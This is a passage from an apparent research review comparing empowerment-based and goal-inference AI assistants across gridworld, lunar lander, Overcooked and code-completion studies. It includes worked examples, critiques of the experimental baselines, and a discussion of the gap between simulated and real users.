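With this rule, people landed 91.7% of the time, up from 68.2% with the always-active copilot. Attempts that ran out of time fell from 13.8% to 0.1%, though crashes rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. In the paper's examples, the copilot stepped in to stop the lander tipping over or to soften its landing, which helps wherever the person wants to land.

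The same paper claims that empowerment assistance typically performs worse than methods that infer the goal, but its experiments did not include an empowerment copilot. The paper does not weight the sites by a belief about the pilot's goal and leaves that to future work.

### How expected cost differs from empowerment

When the posterior is uniform, an expected-cost planner and an empowerment assistant can make the same choice. Suppose the world is deterministic, the goal is equally likely to be any of n states, and a trial has cost C if the person can't reach the goal in time and zero otherwise. If the person can reach k states in time, the expected cost is C · (1 − k/n). The action that minimises this cost also maximises k, and therefore log₂ k, which is the person's empowerment.

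The two assistants diverge once any of these assumptions fails. If speed matters, an action that brings every goal one step closer lowers the expected number of steps to the person's goal by one. But it leaves empowerment unchanged if all the goals were already within the person's horizon and no new states come into range.

Planning over a list of possible goals also differs from empowerment when the list includes only some of the states. The planner ignores options that serve none of the listed goals, whereas empowerment counts them. Ignoring them is an advantage if the list is right. If the true goal is missing, only empowerment gives the assistant a reason to keep it reachable.

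The expected-cost planner in the example and an empowerment assistant can also choose differently when outcomes are uncertain, because empowerment is logarithmic in the number of reachable cells. Suppose one action always leaves the person with four reachable cells, and another leaves them with either one or nine, with equal probability. The second gives five cells on average, so the expected-cost planner prefers it. But its average empowerment is 1.58 bits, compared with 2 bits for the first, so an empowerment assistant prefers the first, safer action.

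In practice, the methods also differ in whose abilities they count. Empowerment counts only what the person's own actions can bring about. Javdani and colleagues simplified their calculations by assuming the person would stop giving input and the robot would finish the task, so their method treats a goal as easy to reach if the robot can reach it, even if the person can't. A robot using this method that could either clear a hallway or carry someone down it might do whichever was quicker.

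Hindsight optimization also assigns no value to finding out what the person wants, because it assumes the goal will soon be known anyway. Javdani and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the person keeps moving the joystick. It is less reasonable when the person is trapped by blocks and the assistant learns only from where they go. An empowerment term would reward opening any side, which would let the person show which way they want to go.

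These differences suggest that a hybrid could help when the goal set may be missing a goal, the planner is crude or the person may want something else later. If the goal set is complete, the model of the person is right and the planner is exact, minimising expected cost already gives the best average result, and adding empowerment can only make it worse.

### Switching to empowerment when the goal is unclear

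Du and colleagues say that switching to empowerment could easily resolve the deadlocks in their gridworld. They did not test this, and a search of research preprints found no later test.

Their results suggest roughly how much such a switch might help. For example, in the centre scenario with a small goal set that lacks the true goal, 45% of trials failed. Suppose a hybrid detects every deadlock, and detecting and clearing it adds ten steps to the 3.3 that successful trials took. The hybrid then averages 0.55 × 3.3 + 0.45 × 13.3 = 7.8 steps with a wrong goal set and 2.57 with a correct one. The empowerment assistant averages 4.8 either way, so the hybrid is faster unless the goal set is wrong more than 43% of the time. Without the switch, and with failures that last 1,000 steps, that threshold was 0.5%.

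A planner that minimises expected cost might avoid some of these deadlocks without a switch, because moving the block off a likely goal and onto an unlikely cell lowers the expected cost. But if the true goal is not in the goal set, moving the block off it does not lower the expected cost.

The harder problem is deciding when to switch. An obvious trigger is high entropy in the posterior over goals. The entropy is 4.58 bits when 24 goals are equally likely, and it falls to zero as the assistant becomes certain. This trigger would work when the assistant is unsure among too many goals, but it can fail when the true goal is missing from the set it considers.

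*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this failure with a simulated robot arm. The robot's model included two goals, and the arm followed the best path to a third. The posterior for one of the modeled goals quickly went to 1, because that goal explained the movement less badly than the other. Any rule based on the posterior alone would have treated the goal as clear.

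Their alternative measures how well each goal explains the person's movement in absolute terms. In its simplest form, the robot's confidence in a goal is

β = t · k / (2 · excess cost)

where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in which the robot moves, and the excess cost is how much more the person's route costs than the best route to that goal. A low β for every known goal suggests that the person wants something else.

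For example, suppose the arm has moved for ten steps in three dimensions, with an excess cost of 30 for goal A and 35 for goal B. Under the usual noisily rational model with β fixed at 1, each unit of excess cost divides the likelihood by e, so the posterior for A is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. But the estimated β is only 30/60 = 0.5 for A and 0.43 for B. The robot contributes a share of 1 − 1/β of the movement if β is above 1 and nothing otherwise, so here the person keeps full control. If the excess cost for A had been 5, its β would have been 3 and the robot would have contributed two thirds of the movement.

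In the simulated tests, this rule left the person in full control when the goal was unknown, while a standard blending method pulled the arm towards a known goal near its path. Zurek and colleagues report that, in a user study, their method outperformed earlier ones when the person's goal was missing from the robot's list and kept its performance when the goal was listed. When a goal is missing, the robot can ask for demonstrations and add the goal to its list.

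This switch has been tested, but it falls back on the person's own control rather than on empowerment. Handing back control makes sense when the person and the assistant steer the same machine. In the block-moving gridworld, the person can't move the blocks, so an assistant that stopped acting would leave the goal covered. Empowerment seems more useful as a fallback in such tasks, where doing nothing can be as harmful as doing the wrong thing.

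Instead of setting a threshold, a designer could let the assistant learn how much to help. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains a network to choose a level of assistance between 0 and 1 from the state, the context and the full posterior, including its entropy. The same approach could set the weight on empowerment, although a network given only the posterior would have trouble recognising when the user's goal is missing from it.

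### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how a gradual switch might work. There are two possible goals, and the assistant has two actions:

- Action A saves one step if the person wants goal 1 and costs one step if they want goal 2.
- Action B adds 0.58 bits to the person's empowerment, which is what they gain when the number of states they can reach rises from two to three. It saves no steps for either goal.

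The assistant scores each action as

Score = expected steps saved + λ · H · bits gained

where H is the entropy of the posterior. With two goals, H runs from 0 when the assistant is certain to 1 when both are equally likely, so it acts as a weight on empowerment. The exchange rate λ says how many steps a bit is worth when the assistant knows nothing about the goal.

Let p be the probability of goal 1 and let λ be 1. Action A scores 2p − 1 and action B scores 0.58 · H. At p = 0.5, B scores higher, 0.58 to 0. At p = 0.95, H is 0.29, so A scores higher, 0.90 to 0.17. The higher-scoring action changes at about p = 0.74, where both score 0.48.

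The exchange rate strongly affects the result. The table shows how probable goal 1 must be before the assistant chooses A. The last column uses a plain weighted sum, which leaves out H.

| Steps per bit (λ) | With the entropy weight | Plain weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.85 | never |
| 10 | 0.98 | never |

If a bit is worth two steps, the plain sum gives B a score of 1.16. Action A can never score more than 1, so the assistant keeps adding options even when it is certain of the goal. The entropy weight prevents this by removing the empowerment term as the assistant becomes certain. But the designer still has to choose λ, and that choice can put the threshold almost anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

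The rule fails when the posterior is concentrated on the wrong goal, because empowerment then gets almost no weight even though the person needs it.

Effective empowerment has a related property. In the theoretical part of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, it measures the information in a person's next action relative to everything they have already done. Once their earlier moves have made their goal clear, their next move is more predictable, so it carries less information. But an assistant that maximises only this quantity has no goal term to rely on instead as the information decreases.

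### The missing three-way test

The search also found no study that compared goal inference, empowerment and a hybrid in the same task. The 2020 gridworld experiment had goal-inference and empowerment assistants but no hybrid. The lander study came closest, but it had no explicit goal-inference copilot, and Du and colleagues report no landing rate for the copilot with a very large bonus.

The missing comparison would be easy to run in the gridworld. All three assistants should have the same simulator, look-ahead and model of the person. The goal-inference assistant should minimise expected cost and treat waiting as evidence. Otherwise, the hybrid might win only because it repairs a weakness that a better goal-inference assistant wouldn't have.

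A hybrid that switches to empowerment also needs to be compared with a control that switches to random moves. If a block covers the goal, moving it to any neighbouring cell uncovers the goal. With four blocks, an assistant that picked a movable block at random would need four tries on average to choose the right one. Escaping the deadlock would therefore be evidence for empowerment only if the hybrid escaped faster or did less harm elsewhere than the random version.

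The test should vary how often the true goal is missing from the goal set, since that largely determines which of the existing assistants does better. It should include people who start out free as well as trapped, people who change their minds halfway, and goals in dead ends, where empowerment is at a disadvantage. Comparing each design with an oracle and a motionless assistant would show how much help was possible and how much the design gave.

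The hybrid has at least one more setting to tune than either method alone, so researchers should choose λ or the switching threshold on one set of boards and test it on another. The hybrid should also have to beat the better single method in each condition, not just the average of the two. Detecting a small difference, such as 98% versus 95% success, with 80% power would take about 600 independent trials per assistant, six times as many as in each of the 2020 scenarios.

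## From simulated humans to real people and larger tasks

Even a careful three-way test in the gridworld would only show how the assistants perform with a simulated person. Nearly all comparisons of empowerment and goal inference have this limitation. Their simulated people differ considerably, but each leaves out some of the ways real people respond when help goes wrong.

### What the proxies leave out

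| Human proxy | Can it signal what it wants? | Does it adapt to the assistant? | Can it change goals? | Can it give up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy mover (block-moving gridworld, 2020) | No, it waits beside a covered goal | No | No | No |
| Degraded optimal pilot (lunar lander, 2020) | Only through its flying commands | No, its fault is fixed | No | No |
| Behaviour-cloned cook (Overcooked, 2024) | Only as far as recorded players did | It reacts to the other cook's position but doesn't learn | It switches jobs as recorded players did | No |
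| A* planner (gridworld with a bystander, 2025) | No | At most by taking another route | Only after reaching one | No |

The cloned cook is the most lifelike of the four, but it probably has no memory, since the clones that Carroll and colleagues built choose each action from the current state of the kitchen alone. A cook without memory can't learn from being blocked by an assistant, even if it happens five times in a row.

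These gaps can bias a comparison in either direction. All the goal-inference failures that Du and colleagues describe happen because the greedy mover waits. A person whose goal was under a block would probably push at it, walk around it, point or complain, and any of these would give the assistant more information than standing still. The benefit depends on how quickly the assistant reacts. In the centre scenario, goal inference with the large goal set took 2.27 steps when it succeeded and failed half the time, while the empowerment assistant averaged 4.8 steps. If a person's signals turned every failure into a success, goal inference would be faster overall as long as each recovery added less than about five steps. In the corner, where it failed only 10% of the time, each recovery could add up to nine.

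Other simplifications favour goal inference. A proxy that always takes the shortest route gives clear evidence of its goal with every step. People stop to look around or follow habits, which makes their movements harder to interpret. The proxies also never change goals partway, so they don't benefit from the extra options that an empowerment assistant keeps open. With a correct small goal set, goal inference was 2.2 steps faster in the centre. If one person in five changed goals on the way, each change would have to add 11 more steps with goal inference than with empowerment to erase that lead.

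The proxies may also make empowerment look better than it is, because a planner that knows the whole board can use any new opening at once. Heitzig and Potham object that the usual empowerment measure doesn't account for bounded rationality, the limits on what people notice and work out. If a door opens behind someone who doesn't see it, their empowerment rises but they are no better off. Heitzig and Potham's own measure accounts for these limits by using a model of how people behave. This makes it more realistic, but errors in the model can distort it, as they can distort goal inference.

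The lander study was the only early comparison to test the same kind of assistant with both simulated pilots and people. The empowerment bonus changed the simulated pilots' landing rates by between −1 and +22 percentage points, and raised people's average rate by 16 points. Results from the Laggy pilot alone, which the researchers used for pretraining, would have suggested that the bonus had no effect.

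### When the assistants met real people

Carroll and colleagues tested more directly whether results with a proxy carry over to people. They trained some Overcooked agents only with other agents, either copies of themselves or a varied population, and trained others with a model that imitated recorded human players. They then paired each agent with a proxy, a similar model built from different recordings. The agents trained with the human model did much better than the rest.

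Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agents trained with human data scored higher in three layouts and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Across all layouts, they did significantly better than the self-trained agents (p = 0.01) and the population-trained ones (p < 0.01). Tests with the proxy had therefore given the correct ranking but exaggerated the difference.

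Carroll and colleagues suggest that the difference shrank because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the agents trained without human data kept to one route for delivering soup, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned to leave that route clear, which the proxy couldn't do. The agents trained with human data benefited less because people had less need to adapt to them.

The ESR assistant's lead in the kitchen might also be smaller with real people than with the cloned cook, because people could learn to work around the predictable faults of AvE or reward inference. They would have more trouble working around the random assistant, which has no habits to learn. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists the lack of tests with real people among its limitations and notes that their behaviour may differ from the simulated policies.

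Carroll and colleagues also found that an assistant can be very sensitive to small errors in its model of its partner. Their planner, which chose its moves by predicting the partner's, did well with an exact model of the proxy. With a clone trained on the other half of the same recordings, it got stuck in loops and did much worse. The same clone was good enough for training an agent by trial and error, so a human model can be adequate for one kind of assistant but not another.

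People also differ from one another. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports an Overcooked study with 25 people, which the researchers ran because simulations can't capture how people adapt to their partners. In Coordination Ring, people followed a variety of conventions, or ways of coordinating. Only one of the study's four agents scored higher than an expert human partner (p = 0.045), and that agent had learned several human-like conventions. A single clone blends the conventions of everyone it learned from, so an assistant that suits the clone may not suit any particular person.

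Testing assistants with people in this game isn't expensive. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played six short episodes, one with each of six types of agent. The median session took 34 minutes, and paying each person $11 came to about $800 in total. After every episode, they rated whether the agent had adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them. Researchers could ask people the same questions after they play with an empowerment assistant.

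### How accurate does a model of the person have to be?

A goal-inference assistant contains a model of the person, which is always somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when actions are continuous, even a tiny error in this model can, in the worst case, ruin the inference. For any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but wants something very different from what the assistant infers.

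The proof relies on a contrived kind of person. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and high numbers normally indicate that they want goal A and low numbers goal B. They pick 0.9, so the assistant infers A. But suppose that people who want B pick numbers in a range one trillionth wide around 0.9 a billion times more often than the model predicts. They still do this less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes their behaviour well overall. Yet 0.9 is far better evidence for B than for A.

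Real people are unlikely to have habits that match the observed data so precisely. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a more encouraging result, which holds if the probability of each action depends on the reward in a sufficiently regular way (the technical condition is strong log-concavity). Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as the reward changes can't become attractive again as it changes further in the same direction. The expected error then satisfies

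E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2 / c) · D

where θ is the true reward parameter, θ̂ is the assistant's estimate, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. D is the average divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the model's predictions in the situations the person encounters. If c is 4 and D is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.05, and halving D halves that limit.

Hong and colleagues checked this in gridworlds and in a version of Lunar Lander where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad. They recorded ten people playing the lander game and trained a model on the recordings to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. An assistant that modeled them as near-perfect pilots could easily have misjudged where they were trying to land.

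The researchers then changed the assistant's model in stages, from a near-perfect pilot to the clone. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, with no sign that a small error in the model led to a disastrous estimate. A low error was expected at the end, because the final model was the same clone that had generated the behaviour, but it is useful to know that a partly correct model already helped.

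This result is encouraging for goal inference, but its proof assumes that the assistant can represent the true reward. It therefore doesn't help when the true goal is missing from the assistant's list, which was one cause of failure in the block-moving task. The limit is also of little use if the model of the person is badly wrong. In Laidlaw and Dragan's kitchens, the noisily rational model predicted people's moves no better than chance. Even an accurate estimate of the reward doesn't guarantee good help. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small errors in the reward, and Carroll and colleagues' planner got stuck in loops although it knew the reward exactly.

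### Goals that cost options

The choice of tasks is another source of bias, and more realistic proxies wouldn't remove it. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper objected that in both of its environments, more reachable states meant a better chance of success. The same is true of most later tasks.

The 2020 team gave its own counterexample, a goal inside a tunnel. Suppose a person is shut in a single cell with a door on each side, and the assistant can open only one. The left door leads to a tunnel one cell wide and three cells long, and the right door leads to a large open room. In three moves, the person could reach three new cells through the left door or nine through the right. Counting the starting cell, the person's empowerment is 2 bits with the left door open and 3.32 bits with the right, so an empowerment assistant opens the door to the room even if the goal is in the tunnel.

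If the goal is equally likely to be in any of those twelve cells, this is the right choice three times out of four. But people often want to reach places with few exits, such as a cupboard, a lift or a bathroom. If the goal is in the tunnel more than half the time, the assistant should open the left door instead. To know this, it needs information about what people tend to want, which the empowerment method was meant to do without.

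Having a child, Myers and colleagues' example of a goal that narrows other options, is a harder case than walking into a tunnel because it can't be undone. They call this kind of conflict perhaps the main risk of their approach, since nobody would want an assistant to discourage a family from having children.

The same conflict arises with any lasting commitment, such as selling a house or signing a contract. The decision leaves only one of two possible outcomes, so an assistant that values options for their own sake has a reason to delay it, even if the person has already made up their mind. The strength of that reason depends on which outcomes the designer counts. For example, parents have choices that a couple without children doesn't, so a measure that included those choices might not fall at all when a couple has a child.

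The closest equivalent in the simulated tasks is landing the spacecraft, which ends the flight. The copilot with too large an empowerment bonus tended to hover instead. The block-moving and cooking tasks have no comparable decision, so an assistant could do well in them without having to help someone give up options on purpose.

### Empowerment as a rule for completing code

In the largest test of empowerment outside small games, Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained language models to suggest the next piece of a Python program (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*). The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, then either writes more code or decides that the program is finished.

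Nobody could count all the programs that someone might still write, so Ellis and colleagues use a much simpler approximation. It starts from effective empowerment for a single action, which here is the information that the programmer's next token (a word or part of a word) carries about the text that follows. This can't be greater than the entropy of the token itself, because a token that everyone could have predicted tells them almost nothing new. The method builds its training examples as follows:

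1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable it finds each of the tokens that actually came next, given the text before it.
3. Find the longest continuation for which −log₂ of the combined probability stays below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.3. Their combined probability is 0.85 after three tokens and 0.25 after four. With η = 0.32, it has to stay above 2^(−0.32), or about 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. With η = 4, the limit is about 0.06, so the suggestion includes the fourth token and continues.

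The mathematics supports letting the assistant write the routine parts, but it doesn't guarantee that the parts left to the person are decisions. Predictable text must have low empowerment because its entropy is low, but unpredictable text can have low empowerment too. The exact wording of a comment, for instance, is hard to predict but usually makes no difference to what the program does. The method also never measures what the programmer can do after accepting a suggestion.

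In practice, the method teaches the assistant to stop when it is unsure what the person will write. A goal-inference assistant that acts only when it is confident would follow a similar rule. A language model also has to make some implicit guess about a program's purpose to predict how it continues. The study instructed all its assistants to try to infer what the person wanted next. The method is therefore less clearly an alternative to goal inference than AvE is, because AvE had no information about the goal.

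### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested their method, called Empower, with two language models acting as the programmer and three smaller ones as assistants. The programmer models attempted 554 competitive programming problems, writing up to ten tokens at a time for at most 50 rounds. They couldn't change anything already in the program.

The alternatives were the same small models without further training, with or without a limit on the length of their suggestions, and versions trained to suggest the next 10 tokens, the next 20, or a random number. None of these explicitly estimated the programmer's goal or asked what it was. The table below shows the share of problems for which the finished program passed all its tests.

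| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

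Empower had the highest pass rate in all six combinations. The standard errors are between one and two percentage points, so its lead over the best alternative is fairly clear in five combinations but not in the sixth (21.8% against 19.8%). Empower also came first on a score that penalizes correct programs for the amount of text the programmer had to read and write.

The abstract gives the average improvement over a trained baseline as 192%. This is close to the largest difference in the table, 28.2% against 9.7%, an increase of 191%. Averaged across all six rows, the increase is smaller but still large, at about 107% over the version trained on the next 20 tokens and 69% over the best alternative.

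The results tables don't include a programmer working alone, so they can't show how much any of the assistants helped. The 50-round limit makes this harder to estimate, because a programmer that rejected every suggestion could write at most 500 tokens, which may be too few for some problems. An assistant could then raise the pass rate partly by adding text that the programmer had no room to write.

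The training data also gave Empower and the other trained assistants an advantage they wouldn't have with a new person. Ellis and colleagues describe a method for learning from text that people have written, but the solutions in their training set came from the same simulated programmer that the assistants went on to help. This may have made predictable text easier to recognise, but it doesn't explain why Empower did better than the others.

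Some of the rankings depended on which model simulated the programmer. The Gemma programmer accepted Empower's suggestions most often. The Llama programmer accepted suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens more often than Empower's. Without tests on people, it would be hard to know which result is closer to how real programmers would respond.

Two recent studies compared simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users varied less and cooperated more than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. They tended to rate the agents more favourably.

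*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Compared with real users, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The study tested conversations rather than gridworlds, so it doesn't show how well a greedy mover or a cloned cook predicts people's scores. It is more relevant to the simulated programmers, who were instructed to accept any suggestion that helped and didn't introduce a bug.

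### Eighteen real programmers

Ellis and colleagues also tested Empower with 18 people. Each person worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes, then with each of two assistants, in random order, for up to 15 minutes each. One assistant was a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

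| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 people preferred Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.031. The difference in relevance was not significant. The reported p-value for the acceptance rates, 0.0002, is about what a test gives if it treats the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. But the suggestions involved only 18 people, so the evidence is probably weaker than this p-value implies.

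People seem to have preferred the assistant that wrote less for them. On average, they accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people kept roughly 570 characters from Empower and 1,430 from the untrained model after deletions. This preference fits Ellis and colleagues' view that a good assistant completes the obvious parts and then stops. Judging the assistants only by how much work they saved might have reversed the ranking.

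The people accepted only 8% of the suggestions from the small model trained with Empower, while the two simulated programmers accepted 67% and 32% from the same model. This is partly because people saw a new suggestion every few seconds and could ignore it by typing on, whereas a simulated programmer had to consider each one.

The user study also used a much less cautious assistant than the simulations did. It set η to 4 instead of 0.32 because people in a pilot study had tended to prefer the higher value. By the paper's formula, that change lowers the required combined probability from about 80% to 6%.

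The study doesn't report how many people solved their problem with each assistant or how long they took, so it can't confirm the main result of the simulations, a higher pass rate. Its questionnaire also had no question about whether people felt in control, although preserving human control is a large part of the case for empowerment.

The choice of baseline also limits the conclusions. The study compared a trained assistant with an untrained one, so some of the preference could come from training on short pieces of code, regardless of the rule that decided where they ended. Useful controls would have included an untrained model that stopped when it became unsure, an assistant that asked the programmer about their plan, and one that guessed several plans and suggested only code that suited all of them.

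A search of research preprints found no direct successor to this study from 2026. Ellis and colleagues cite related work on larger tasks by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, who found in 2025 that effective empowerment correlated closely with how well language-model agents performed. Song and colleagues didn't train assistants to empower people.

### Who built the comparisons

The main results in favour of empowerment come from three successive projects by an overlapping group, so their agreement counts for less than three separate replications would. Anca Dragan, a researcher at UC Berkeley, co-wrote the AvE, ESR and code-completion papers, and her four co-authors on the ESR paper also worked on the code study. This doesn't mean that they favoured one side. Dragan also co-wrote the paper that introduced the assistance game, on which much work on goal inference builds, and Hong and colleagues'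 defence of reward inference.

The inference baselines are a greater concern. Du and colleagues built the goal-inference assistant that their own method outperformed, and described it so briefly that a reviewer asked how it worked. Myers and colleagues then reused that baseline in their harder gridworlds and chose the reward-inference method themselves. The failures of goal inference in 2020 and 2024 are therefore weaker evidence against goal inference in general than failures of two separate baselines would have been. Researchers tend to put more effort into their own method than into the one they hope to beat, and this goal-inference baseline had an obvious weakness in how it treated waiting.

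Studies supporting goal inference have the same gap, since neither Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study nor the paper on the IDA copilot tested an empowerment assistant.

Two of the gridworld studies shared no authors with the AvE and ESR papers. But Franzmeyer and colleagues had no goal-inference assistant, and the goal-directed assistant that Yang and colleagues tested probably knew the goal. The AvE and ESR papers are therefore apparently the only ones to test empowerment against an assistant that had to work out what the person wanted. The AvE and ESR teams both released their code, so researchers who favour goal inference could test their own assistants on the same boards.
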